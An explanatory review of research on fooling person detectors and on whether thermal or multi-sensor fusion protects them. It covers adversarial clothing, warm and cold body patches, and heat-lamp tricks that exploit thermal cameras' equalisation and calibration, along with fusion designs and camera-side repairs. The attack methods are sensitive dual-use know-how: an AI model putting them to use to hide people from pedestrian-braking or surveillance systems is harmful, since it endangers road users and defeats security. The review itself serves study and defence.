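# Whether thermal, depth or multi-sensor fusion makes camera-based person detection robust

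## Why would a second kind of sensor help a person detector?

A person detector is a trained model that draws boxes around people in images or other sensor data and gives each box a confidence score. Cars use these detectors to brake for pedestrians, security systems use them to raise alarms, and some robots use them to slow down or stop when someone comes near. Most detectors use ordinary colour cameras, which are cheap and give detailed pictures.

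Camera-based detectors miss people when conditions differ from the training data, especially at night. Such a difference is called a natural shift if nobody caused it deliberately. Detectors also miss people who carry or wear certain printed patterns, which an attacker can design for this purpose. A common response to both problems is sensor fusion, which combines the camera's data with data from a sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as a thermal camera, depth sensor, lidar or radar.

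### From image to boxes

A detector scores many candidate boxes in a single pass, and a later step discards most of them. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how this works in YOLOv2, a popular detector of the time. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original and outputs five candidate boxes for each grid cell. Each box has a position, a width and height, a score for whether it contains any object, and a score for each object class in the training data, including "person". Several boxes usually cover the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group and deletes the others.

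Newer detectors differ more in detail than in principle. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that by default returns at most 300 scored boxes per image and needs no clean-up step. The model's optional dense output, with 8,400 candidate locations, is usually slightly more accurate but still needs the clean-up.

The installer chooses a confidence threshold, and the system ignores every box that scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more people. The miss rate is the share of people present whom the detector fails to report at a given threshold. Benchmarks usually count a person as found if the overlap between the reported box and the true one is more than half of the area the two cover together.

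Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers also use summary scores. Average precision (AP) summarises accuracy over all thresholds, and mAP is the mean AP over object classes; higher is better for both. The log-average miss rate, common in pedestrian research, averages the miss rate at nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image, and lower is better.

In the dark, a camera-based detector can miss most people and still raise many false alarms. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of off-the-shelf detectors on a hand-labelled sequence from night-time drives around Helsinki, with 1,173 people in it. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, a standard YOLO model found 15.4% of the people, and about four in ten of its boxes were wrong.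 The test was hard because many of the pedestrians were far from the car. But fine-tuning the same model on some 51,000 automatically labelled images from the same drives raised the share found only to 20.8%, so more training data can only partly make up for too little light reaching the sensor.

### How a printed pattern defeats a camera detector

An attacker only has to push the person's score below the threshold, and the system will then act as if nobody were there. Changing pixel values inside the camera would do this, but it requires hacking into the camera system, as *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out. An attacker can change what stands in front of the lens without that access.

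An adversarial pattern is a pattern or object optimised to make a detector fail on the person or thing carrying it. The attack keeps the network fixed and adjusts the pattern, unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the network. A program pastes a candidate pattern onto people in many photographs, runs the detector, and calculates how each part of the pattern affects the detector's score for the person. It then changes the pattern slightly to lower that score and repeats the process.

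A pattern that works in one photograph often fails in the next, because the angle, the lighting or the size has changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this through a method they named expectation over transformation, which optimises the average result over many simulated views instead of the result in one. For a person detector the objective becomes:

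minimise over *p*: E<sub>*t* ~ *T*</sub> [ *s*( *t*(*p*) ) ]

Here *p* is the pattern, *t* is one simulated view (a rotation, a change of size or brightness, some camera noise), *T* is the range of views the program draws from, *s* is the detector's confidence score for the person carrying the pattern, and E is the average. Athalye's group tested the method on image classifiers, not detectors. On average, the classifier gave their altered images the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of random transformations, and it labelled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints.

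The formula also indicates where such a pattern should fail. Its effect is not guaranteed outside the range *T*, at a distance or in a light that the attacker did not simulate. And because *s* is the score of one detector using one sensor, the search does not optimise the pattern against any other. Attackers who know the detector's internals (a white-box attack) can run the search directly. Those who can at most observe its outputs (a black-box attack) often depend on transfer, meaning that a pattern works against a detector it was not optimised for.

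Thys and colleagues were the first to attack person detection in this way, using a white-box attack on YOLOv2 with a square patch that a person holds in front of the body. At a threshold of 0.4, the patch reduced the share of people found from 100% to 26.46%, while a square of random noise reduced it to 87.14%. The starting figure is 100% by definition, because the team took the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as the truth. These results come from patches inserted digitally into photographs. The team also filmed a printed version and found that it worked "quite well", but did not count detections. The patch had to be near the middle of the body, and it transferred poorly to detectors of a different design.

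Later attacks removed many of these limits. Researchers moved from a held patch to printed T-shirts, then to patterns that repeat across a whole garment and work from all sides, and then to textures that resemble ordinary camouflage. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of targets left undetected under the test's own thresholds. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) physically tested a shirt and trousers on two wearers. The clothes had a success rate of 96.06% against an undefended camera detector and more than 64% against each of nine defended versions.

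The newest clothing does better still in simulation. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a 97.5% attack success rate for camouflage clothing against YOLOv5, a later model in the YOLO family. In the same test, the 2019 patch reached 12.6%, no more than random, unoptimised camouflage (12.8%). An attack success rate means little without such a control, because detectors miss some people anyway. Success still fell with distance, from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9. Attacks now transfer much better between detectors. A texture optimised on YOLOv8 succeeded against YOLO26 in 63.2% of cases, so keeping the choice of detector secret no longer gives much protection.

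### What the other sensors measure

All these garments are arrangements of colour, and colour is what an ordinary camera records. Other sensors measure something else.

| Sensor | What it measures | In darkness | Printed colours on clothing | Typical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Reflected visible light | Needs lighting | Appear directly in the image | Glare, bad weather, no direct measure of distance |
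| Thermal camera | Long-wave infrared radiation from warm surfaces | Works | Barely show | Little texture; weak contrast against warm backgrounds |
| Depth sensor | Distance at each pixel | Depends on the type | Leave the body's shape unchanged | Short range; strong sunlight can swamp projected light |
| Lidar | Distance by laser pulses, as a cloud of 3D points | Works | Leave the body's shape unchanged | No colour; few points on distant people |
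| Radar | Distance and speed by radio waves | Works | No effect | Coarse angular resolution; spurious echoes |

A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that every object above absolute zero gives off, so it needs no other light. Headlights that dazzle a colour camera hardly affect it. According to *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026), people often stand out strongly from natural backgrounds in a thermal image, especially in low light or shadow, while the colour image supplies structure, texture and context. One practical drawback is that glass blocks long-wave infrared, so Bouzoulas and colleagues had to mount their thermal camera on the car's roof instead of behind the windscreen.

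Depth sensors are harder to generalise about because the name covers several devices. Some project their own light and measure how it falls on the scene or how long it takes to return. Stereo sensors compare two ordinary camera images and calculate distance from the small shifts between them. A stereo sensor therefore still needs light and visible detail, so the way it senses a scene differs less from that of the colour camera it is added to than its depth output suggests.

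Lidar and radar both send out their own signal. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving vehicles, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) credit lidar with precise depth and radar with robust sensing in fog and rain, though radar's resolution is lower. In *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) rate common sensors on a scale from poor to excellent. The colour camera gets "excellent" for angular resolution and "poor" for coping with changes of light and with weather; radar gets the opposite on all three. Infrared sensors get only "fair" for changes of light, and they share the camera's "poor" for weather. So two sensors can differ in their physics and still share a weakness. When one cause disables two supposedly redundant channels together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

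### Four ways to combine two sensors

Suppose someone is standing in an unlit yard. A camera detector alone would give this person a score of 0.2, a thermal detector alone would give 0.9, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. The combined system's output depends on the stage at which it combines the two sensors' data and the method it uses.

Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data. The thermal image becomes a fourth channel next to red, green and blue, and one network processes all four. This requires good registration, meaning that each point in the scene has to fall at the same position in both images. In mid fusion, each image first passes through its own layers, and the network then merges the resulting features, the intermediate patterns from which it computes its boxes. Both designs produce one score rather than a separate score for each sensor, such as 0.2 and 0.9, and training determines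 how much weight each sensor carries. The scores from two separate detectors therefore can't be used to tell whether this person will clear the threshold in a fused one.

Late fusion combines finished detections, so the arithmetic is open to inspection. Taking the higher score gives 0.9 and an alarm. Averaging gives 0.55, barely an alarm. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, derive a third rule from Bayes' theorem:

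P(person | camera, thermal) ∝ P(person | camera) × P(person | thermal) / P(person)

Suppose the camera detector gives a score of 0.2 and the thermal detector gives 0.9. With equal prior odds, the case for a person is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the case against is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the fused score is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. This rule is optimal if the two measurements are conditionally independent, meaning that once a person is known to be there, the camera image carries no further information about the thermal image. If the camera detector produces no box, the method treats its evidence as missing and keeps the thermal score of 0.9. Oddly, a faint camera detection therefore lowers the fused score more than no detection does.

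Some late-fusion rules keep a detection only if both sensors find the person. To reduce false alarms, *Strip-Fusion* (Kanu-Asiegbu, Jotwani and Du, 2026) discards low-scoring boxes from the visible and thermal images, keeps only pairs that overlap, and averages their two scores. If it discards the camera's box, which scored 0.2, the person in the yard will be missing from the output even though the thermal box scored 0.9.

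Independent channels are the strict version of late fusion. Each sensor has its own detector, the detectors share no learned parts, and only a fixed rule combines their outputs. With the rule "alarm if either score exceeds 0.5", the person in the yard sets off the alarm, but so does a false alarm from either channel. *Strip-Fusion* has a visible and a thermal branch, but they are not independent channels because the network mixes features from both images before either branch finishes, so a disturbance in one image can affect both sets of boxes.

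The choice among these designs matters a lot in practice. Chen and colleagues compared them on KAIST, a public set of paired visible and thermal street images, excluding people who were small or partly hidden. The figures are log-average miss rates in per cent.

| Detector | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14.56 | 27.42 | 18.67 |
| Thermal only | 24.59 | 7.76 | 18.99 |
| Early fusion | 26.30 | 6.61 | 19.36 |
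| Mid fusion | 17.55 | 9.30 | 14.48 |
| Late fusion, average score | 21.68 | 15.16 | 19.53 |
| Late fusion, higher score | 13.25 | 6.42 | 10.78 |
| Late fusion, Bayes rule | 10.21 | 5.45 | 8.62 |

The two sensors complement each other because the camera works better by day and the thermal camera works better by night. But combining them does not always improve detection. Early fusion did worse by day than the camera alone, and averaging the scores did worse overall than either sensor alone. Fusion by Bayes' rule, which needs no training on paired images, had an overall miss rate less than half that of either sensor alone.

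### The case for fusion

A second kind of sensor should make a person detector harder to attack because visible light, heat, distance and radio echoes are different physical quantities, and there is no particular reason for a pattern optimised against one to disturb another. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to defeat fused detectors in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, but they accept that patterns made for visible images do not transfer effectively to thermal ones, or the other way round, and that multimodal detectors are "commonly assumed to be relatively robust". Shi and colleagues likewise credit the combination of radar and camera with better reliability and fault tolerance. An attacker who faces several sensors would have to defeat all of them at once, on the same moving body and from every side, with materials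 that suit each kind of physics, which is much harder than printing a shirt.

However, an attacker must defeat every sensor only if one working sensor is enough to raise the alarm. If the sensors must agree, defeating the easiest one is enough. In early and mid fusion, whether one working sensor is enough depends on what the network has learned, which only testing can show.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared camera-only, lidar-only and combined versions of one detector on street scenes with cars, pedestrians and cyclists. On unaltered data, early fusion reached an mAP of 0.361, against 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. When only one sensor's data was disturbed, the combined models also generally held up better than the model that relied on that sensor alone. This is a fair test of whether an intact sensor can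 compensate for a disturbed one, but a more limited test of safety for people, because there were 202 test images, the disturbances were digital, and the localised ones covered cars, not pedestrians.

The KAIST figures support the claim that fusion raises average accuracy, but only for the better designs and in ordinary scenes where both sensors work. They do not support the claims that fusion tolerates a failed sensor or resists an attacker, which advocates often do not separate from the claim about accuracy.

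To show that a fused detector tolerates a failed sensor, it has to be tested with one sensor failing. *TriNetra* (2026) reports such a test for a visible-thermal surveillance system. The detector reached 66.7 mAP with clean thermal input at full weight but only 25.0 with the thermal input switched off, so its high accuracy depended heavily on the thermal sensor. With a saturated thermal image still at full weight, it scored 14.6, which means a faulty thermal sensor harmed this model more than an absent one.

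Resistance to an attacker is harder to establish than either, because an attacker looks for the worst case rather than the average one and may know the fusion rule. Tests that disturb one sensor at a time, as in the 2020 comparison, don't cover an attacker who prepares for both. Even among such tests, results differ. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021), a study of a single fusion model, concludes that a second input gave only "limited defense". Evidence is also scarce, since most of the 48 attack studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed deal with one sensor in isolation and only a few examine fusion.

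## Can a thermal person detector be fooled?

Printed colours barely show in a thermal image, so a patterned shirt will not hide its wearer from a thermal person detector. But some researchers have fooled these detectors by putting warm or cold shapes on the body, which changes how the person looks in infrared. Others have placed a heat source elsewhere in the scene, where it disturbs the processing that turns the sensor's readings into an image. Sunlight and exhaust pipes can cause some of the same disturbances.

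### Why thermal patterns are coarse

A colour camera records three values per pixel, and a printer can reproduce nearly any combination of them in fine detail. A thermal camera records only one value per pixel, the strength of the infrared radiation arriving from that direction. This depends on the surface's temperature and emissivity (how much radiation the material gives off at a given temperature). An attacker can therefore vary only the brightness in the thermal image, using surfaces that are warmer, colder or less emissive than their surroundings.

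Fine detail is also hard to keep in a thermal pattern. Heat spreads through materials and escapes into the air, and *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason heated patterns lose their sharp edges and drift from the design. Thermal cameras also have few pixels, so narrow stripes or small squares on a person some metres away blur together. The physical tests described below include one with a 160 × 120 pixel camera and two with 384 × 288 pixel cameras.

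Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, ran into these limits when they applied the 2019 method for printed patches to thermal images. In simulation, the pattern cut the detector's average precision by 74.57%, but it consisted of fine grey speckle that the team saw no practical way to reproduce with warm objects, so they abandoned it. They then limited the pattern to smooth warm spots, like those a small bulb produces in a thermal image. This reduced the number of adjustable values nearly a thousandfold, but the pattern still cut average precision by 64.12% in simulation.

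Later thermal attacks follow the same approach. Their objective resembles the one for printed patterns, except that a short list of shape parameters replaces the free choice of every pixel:

minimise over *θ* in *Ω*: E<sub>*x* ~ *D*, *t* ~ *T*</sub> [ *s*( *t*(*x* ⊕ *θ*) ) ]

Here *θ* describes the shapes, *Ω* is the set of shapes that someone could make, *x* is an image of a person from the dataset *D*, and *x* ⊕ *θ* is that image with the shapes drawn on the body. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for printed patterns. Because the shapes have so few parameters, a program can try many candidates and keep those that lower the detector's score, so many thermal attacks are black-box attacks.

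Coarse shapes are enough to fool the detector because a thermal image of a person has little texture. The detector has to rely largely on a bright, continuous body outline, which a few cold areas can break up. The cold areas also cover part of the body, as any object would, so a control with unoptimised shapes of similar size is especially important.

### From a board of bulbs to hidden patches

Zhu and colleagues included such a control in their 2021 study. They filmed people walking the same route with a board of small bulbs held in front of the body, with a blank board of the same size, and with no board. They recorded ten videos indoors and ten outdoors, at distances of 3 to 15 metres, which gave 1,853 frames for each condition. The bulb board lowered the average precision of YOLOv3, the detector it was optimised against, by 34.48%. The blank board lowered it by 14.91%, so a large part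 of the effect came from holding up any board.

The bulb pattern was less effective against other detectors. In simulation, it lowered the average precision of two of them by 11.60% and 25.86%. A new pattern, optimised against three detectors together, lowered the average precision of the same two by 21.67% and 25.17% in physical tests, although neither was among the three.

A board of glowing bulbs is conspicuous, so it is of limited use to an attacker. In *HOTCOLD Block*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced it with plain warm and cold blocks that fit under clothing. Each block appears in the image as a patch of uniform grey, so the program can choose only its size, shape and position. In simulation, the team's standard optimised layout reduced the average precision of a thermal YOLOv5 detector from 94.8% to 43.0% and hid 40.4% of the people the detector had previously found. Randomly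 placed blocks, under the same limits on number and size, hid 23.9%. This advantage almost disappeared with more and larger blocks. At the greatest coverage the team tried, the optimised layout hid 89.9% of people and the random one 88.4%.

Their physical test used only 112 images from eight videos. The attack success rate was above 95% at 1 and 2 metres but fell to 36% at 3 metres and 31% at 4. The team attributes the drop to the camera's low resolution, which distorted the shapes. The blocks also have to face the camera, so the effect weakens when the wearer turns.

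In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023) placed blocks on the front, side and back of the body. Their physical success rate exceeded 80% at most combinations of distance and angle, and the lowest was 40.8%. For a person facing the camera, it was 100% at 3.8 metres, 80.6% at 5.4, 91.2% at 7.0 and 100% at 8.6. An attack that depends on visible shapes should weaken with distance, so these uneven figures probably reflect a small number of images at each position. In simulation, optimised blocks hid 49.2% of people, only slightly more than the 44.6% hidden by random blocks. The exact shape may not matter much either. In *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024) report average physical success rates of 61.1% for simple lines and 61.2% for triangles, although ellipses reached 96.2%.

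These results leave open whether optimisation adds much to plain covering. The best evidence that it does is *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the researchers behind the bulb board. They modelled the clothed body in three dimensions from real infrared photographs and optimised the position of insulating patches for every viewing direction. The patches are inside the garment, which looks ordinary to the eye. Against YOLOv9, a much newer detector than YOLOv3, the clothing succeeded in 80.11% of cases indoors and 76.85% outdoors, compared with 26.53% and 23.03% for randomly placed patches.

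| Attack | Type of test | Measure | Optimised | Unoptimised control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board, Zhu and colleagues, 2021 | Physical | Loss of average precision | 34.48% | 14.91% (blank board) |
| Warm and cold blocks, Wei and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated | Attack success rate | 40.4% | 23.9% (random blocks) |
| Blocks on several sides, Hu and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated | Attack success rate | 49.2% | 44.6% (random blocks) |
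| Clothing, Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Physical, indoors | Attack success rate | 80.11% | 26.53% (random patches) |

All these patterns are fixed once made, and one that blends into a warm street may stand out in a field. Chen and colleagues, who work on military camouflage, built a patch whose emissivity changes electrically, so it can switch patterns without changing temperature. Their fixed patches succeeded on average 76.55% of the time in physical tests, and switching between patterns raised this to as much as 91.55% in complex surroundings. Other researchers have combined thermal and visible patterns to attack both kinds of camera at once.

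### One patch pattern for everyone

Many earlier thermal attacks needed a new optimisation for each person, pose or scene. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for a universal patch, a single arrangement of cold shapes that works for anyone who wears it. Their program tests each candidate on every person in the dataset, with simulated clothing wrinkles, changes of size and position, and sensor noise. It keeps the arrangement that most lowers the detector's average confidence score. This is also a black-box attack. The shapes have smooth, curved edges, which suit the way heat spreads.

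The team trained nine detectors on thermal street images, keeping only people taller than 120 pixels. On unaltered images, the detectors reached average precisions between 88.0% and 93.0%. An attack counted as successful if the detector had found the person before the attack and gave a score below 0.5 afterwards. The figures below are simulated success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Average of nine detectors | Most resistant detector | Least resistant detector |
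|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR v1.3 (streets and highways) | 58.75 | 20.20 | 89.91 |
| FLIR v2 (different sensor data) | 63.44 | 24.39 | 94.78 |
| LLVIP (night scenes) | 72.12 | 45.45 | 97.17 |
| MFNet (complex backgrounds) | 77.90 | 46.83 | 95.16 |
| M3FD (varied weather) | 52.59 | 12.84 | 91.74 |

"Universal" has a limited meaning here, because the team optimised a separate pattern for each pairing of detector and dataset. When they reused a pattern optimised on YOLOv3 and the first dataset, it had success rates between 34.27% and 77.01% against YOLOv3 on the other four datasets. On the first dataset, it succeeded in 60.20% of cases against Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, but in only 14.30% against DETR. DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of the image to one another. It was also the most resistant detector in the 2023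 test by Wei and colleagues, with an attack success rate of 4.5%. However, a related transformer model missed 72.22% of people on the night dataset when the attack targeted it directly, so the choice of architecture does not reliably protect a detector.

For the physical test, the team photographed people outdoors at seven distances, wearing cold patches in the optimised arrangement. The attack on the YOLOv3 detector succeeded in 92.59% of cases overall. It succeeded in every case from 4.8 to 6.0 metres, in about 97% at 6.6 and 7.2 metres, in 87.10% at 7.8 metres and in 85.29% at 8.4 metres.

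That figure deserves some caution because it comes from 232 images, one camera and one detector design from 2018. The study reports no physical test with unoptimised patches, so we can't tell how many of the misses plain cold patches of the same size would also have caused. The simulated comparisons suggest they would have caused quite a few. When the program sampled layouts at random and kept the best, the success rate was 55.41%, against 62.42% for the full search. Making the shapes as bright as possible instead of as dark as possible still gave 51.59%. The physical rate is also surprisingly far above the simulated 62.42% against the same detector, probably because the outdoor scenes, with one person close to the camera, were easier for the attacker than the street dataset.

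Whether the patch works also depends on the detection threshold. If it lowers someone's score from 0.9 to 0.4, that counts as a success in the study, which uses a threshold of 0.5, but an alarm system with a threshold of 0.25 would still report the person. An installer therefore can't use the study's success rate to predict how often a system with a different threshold would fail.

The team tested two defences in simulation, using YOLOv3 and the MFNet dataset. Without a defence, the attack's success rate was 86.21%. The first defence detects the patch area and fills it with plausible image content. It reduced the rate only to 66.09%, perhaps because the smooth shapes cover too much of the body for the missing heat to be reconstructed. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, reduced the rate to 28.16%. The rate rose to 36.89% when the program optimised a new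 pattern against the retrained detector.

Adversarial training also worked well in the 2023 studies. Wei and colleagues report that retraining raised average precision under attack from 43.0% to 91.6%. Hu and colleagues cut the success rate of optimised blocks from 49.2% to 14.9% by training their detector on images with randomly placed blocks. Much of the weakness may therefore come from small training sets that contain few partly covered people. The researchers had fine-tuned these detectors on roughly 700 to 1,000 thermal images. A commercial product trained on far more could be harder to fool, but none of these studies tested one.

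### How the camera's own processing can hide a person

The attacks described so far require the person to wear or carry something. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, at the security conference NDSS 2026) used a heat lamp placed elsewhere in the scene. The lamp gives off little or no visible light, so drivers and pedestrians don't notice it. The attacker needs to know roughly how the camera processes its images, which manuals often describe, but needs no access to the camera or the detector. The study examined three effects, one each in equalisation, calibration and the lens.

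Equalisation assigns a shade of grey to each temperature. A thermal sensor distinguishes many thousands of intensity levels, but the image that reaches the detector usually has only 256. Most of a street scene lies within a narrow range of temperatures, so a simple conversion would make it look nearly uniform. Many cameras therefore use plateau equalisation. The camera counts how many pixels have each intensity, caps these counts at a set value called the plateau limit, and redistributes the excess. This preserves detail that would be lost if a few common temperatures took up most of the grey levels.

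If no peak reaches the limit, there is nothing to cut off. According to the study, the camera then behaves almost linearly, and the output is:

*I*<sub>out</sub> = *α* × (*I* − *I*<sub>min</sub>) / (*I*<sub>max</sub> − *I*<sub>min</sub>) × 255

*I* is the pixel's original intensity, *I*<sub>min</sub> and *I*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest intensities in the image, and *α* is a constant for the camera. One hot object raises *I*<sub>max</sub>, which darkens everything else.

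Suppose the coldest thing in view is at 15 °C, the hottest is at 35 °C, a wall is at 20 °C and a pedestrian is at 33 °C. If intensity were proportional to temperature and *α* were 1, the pedestrian would have a grey level of 230 and the wall 64. If an object at 215 °C then came into view, the pedestrian would drop to 23 and the wall to 6, even if their temperatures stayed the same. The difference between them would shrink from 166 levels to 17, and the pedestrian would nearly disappear against the wall.

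The formula contains no positions, and in the measurements a lamp did reduce a pedestrian's brightness by the same proportion wherever the pedestrian stood in the view. More distant lamps had less effect, but even a lamp 20 metres from the camera halved the pedestrian's brightness.

The other two effects mainly make the detector report people who aren't there. Thermal sensors drift as they warm up, so the camera recalibrates every few minutes. It averages recent images, estimates how much of each pixel's reading is drift, and subtracts that amount until the next calibration. If a hot object stays in one place during calibration, the camera counts part of its heat as drift. It keeps subtracting that amount after the object is gone, which leaves a dark patch where the object was. A person-shaped heat source leaves a person-shaped patch, which can appear after the attacker has left.

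Lens artefacts arise when heat reflects between the surfaces of the lens and produces a second, fainter image, called a ghost. The ghost appears on the opposite side of the image centre from its source. If the centre is at (*x*<sub>o</sub>, *y*<sub>o</sub>) and the source at (*x*<sub>s</sub>, *y*<sub>s</sub>), the ghost is at (2*x*<sub>o</sub> − *x*<sub>s</sub>, 2*y*<sub>o</sub> − *y*<sub>s</sub>). In a thermal camera the ghost keeps the shape of its source, whereas in an ordinary camera it usually takes the polygonal shape of the lens opening.

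### What happened in simulation and on the road

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three commercial thermal cameras, the InfiRay T2S, the FLIR Boson and the FPV XK-C130, with three detectors: YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. They first added the measured disturbances to images from the FLIR driving dataset. They report that the equalisation effect reduced mAP for pedestrians by up to 50%. In the detailed results, mAP fell below 0.1 for all three detectors when the source was hot enough. But the two YOLO models started at only 0.35 and 0.30, so they detected pedestrians poorly on this dataset even without an attack. The result for Faster R-CNN is more convincing because it started at 0.73.

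Other equalisation methods did not remove the problem. In simulation, the detectors missed 66% to 81% of pedestrians with a method that adjusts contrast region by region, and 72% to 87% with one that treats dark and bright pixels separately.

The objection about weak detectors doesn't apply to the outdoor tests, because without the lamp all three detectors found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time at night. With the lamp on, they missed the pedestrian in every image from the T2S and the Boson, by night and by day. The team then mounted the cameras on a car and drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing next to the lamp. With the Boson, all three detectors again missed the pedestrian every time. With the T2S, both YOLO models missed every time and Faster R-CNN missed 93% of the time. The XK-C130 did better, with miss rates between 43% and 78%, possibly because its maker uses a different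 equalisation method.

For the night-time test, the team set the Boson's plateau limit high enough to make the camera respond linearly. The Boson result shows what happens under that condition, but not how often the condition occurs in normal use. The scenes were also controlled, with a researcher as the pedestrian. The detectors were open research models rather than a car maker's software, and they ran at default thresholds of 0.25 for YOLO and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN. A lower threshold might have recovered some detections, but with miss rates near 100%, there is little reason to expect that a small adjustment would be enough.

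It was also easy to make the detectors report people who weren't there. At 40 km/h, the patches left by a disturbed calibration caused false pedestrian detections in at least 91.8% of cases with the T2S, 83.6% with the XK-C130 and 55.1% with the Boson. Ghosts were less practical. They worked well when the camera stood still, but when a small vehicle drove towards the source at 2.5 km/h, the success rate fell to 76% for Faster R-CNN and to 28% and 24% for the YOLO models. A false detection is usually less dangerous than a missed person, but it can make a car brake hard in traffic.

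The same study tested two models that fuse thermal and colour images. One was an early-fusion version of Faster R-CNN, and the other was DAMSDet, a mid-fusion model that selects the more useful features from each image. Both had a pedestrian mAP of at least 0.94 on undisturbed data, well above the thermal-only detectors. The team disturbed only the thermal image.

The paper's summary gives a 45% drop in mAP for fusion, but for pedestrians the early-fusion model lost 0.80, nearly all its accuracy, and DAMSDet lost 0.31. For cars, the losses were 0.10 and 0.18. The intact colour image therefore gave DAMSDet some protection when detecting pedestrians, but gave the early-fusion model very little. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate pedestrians with brightness in the thermal image, and so failed when pedestrians were dark. Ghosts created false pedestrians in up to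 98.0% of DAMSDet's images, compared with 91.1% for the early-fusion model, probably because DAMSDet favours thermal features when it rates the colour image as poor. These fusion results are all simulated.

### Which effects need no attacker

The condition that allows the equalisation effect is common. Bhupathiraju and colleagues checked three public thermal datasets and found that 19%, 35% and 61% of their scenes would stay below a plateau limit of 2,500, which is within the range camera makers use. In such scenes the camera already responds linearly. On a sunny day, for example, shaded areas can lose detail because sunlit surfaces take up most of the grey levels. Any very hot object in view could make this worse, whether or not someone put it there on purpose.

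Calibration errors can also arise by accident. The researchers list direct sunlight, vehicle tailpipes and motorcycle exhausts as possible causes, and a car waiting behind another at a traffic light could have a tailpipe in view for a minute or more. The experiments used a small lamp, and the researchers expect that larger hot surfaces, such as engine parts, could have similar effects from farther away. Ghosts could also occur naturally, but a ghost keeps the shape of its source, so an exhaust pipe is unlikely to produce one that looks like a person.

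But the experiments measured misses and false detections only with the lamp. The dataset figures show how often the camera's settings would allow the equalisation effect, but not how often it makes people disappear from the image, so it is still unknown how often ordinary heat sources hide pedestrians in daily use. Warm surroundings and insulating clothing can also weaken a person's thermal contrast, even when the processing works as intended.

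### Repairs inside the camera

The three processing effects have fairly specific causes, so they are easier to fix than a detector's general weakness to unusual shapes. Bhupathiraju and colleagues modified the equalisation algorithm to detect and ignore the sharp spike that a very hot source creates in the distribution of intensities, so that the source no longer determines how the camera divides up the grey levels. This reduced the drop in mAP from 50% to 4%. In real images with a lamp next to a pedestrian, 100 at each distance, Faster R-CNN found the pedestrian in 96.3% of frames at 20 metres, 98.1% at 15 metres and 100% at 10 and 5 metres. The change barely altered 565 images that contained only natural heat sources such as sunlight.

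To repair calibration, the camera stops updating a pixel's correction if it rises for too long, as it does in front of a constant heat source. People move slightly even when they stand still, so the corrections for their pixels fluctuate and the camera seldom pauses them. In a five-minute test with a pedestrian in view, the updates paused for only 3.6 seconds and the detector's confidence stayed at 92%. To remove ghosts, the algorithm looks for very hot regions and darkens the mirrored position on the other side of the image. This removed all the ghosts in the test, but it would presumably also darken a real person standing there.

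The repairs have not yet been tested against an attacker who knows about them and adapts, and the universal patch regained some of its success once the program could optimise it against the retrained detector. The repairs also don't protect against warm or cold shapes on the body, because these are part of the scene the camera is supposed to show. A camera maker would have to build the repairs into the camera, since they work on the raw readings before the image reaches the detector. The team reported its findings to the makers of the three cameras and was still waiting for a response when it wrote the paper.

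## Does combining visible and thermal images stop the attack?

Fusion often defeats a pattern that works on only one of the two cameras, but not reliably one made for both. Researchers have built such dual-camera patterns since at least 2022. The most thoroughly tested one, a shirt and trousers from 2026, hid its wearers from every type of fused detector in simulation and in most images from physical tests.

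### One garment, two images

An attacker who wants to fool both cameras has to fit two patterns onto the same garment. Ink barely shows in the thermal image, and materials that do show there have their own colour, so they replace or dim the print when they are on the outside of the garment. A purely thermal attack, such as the universal patch by Hu and colleagues, avoids this problem but isn't designed to fool a colour camera.

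Printed patterns can show up in thermal images because different colours absorb different amounts of heat. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses this effect to make a single printed patch that affects both the visible and the thermal image. But according to *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026), such patches need extreme contrasts, such as pure black next to pure white, and people notice them easily.

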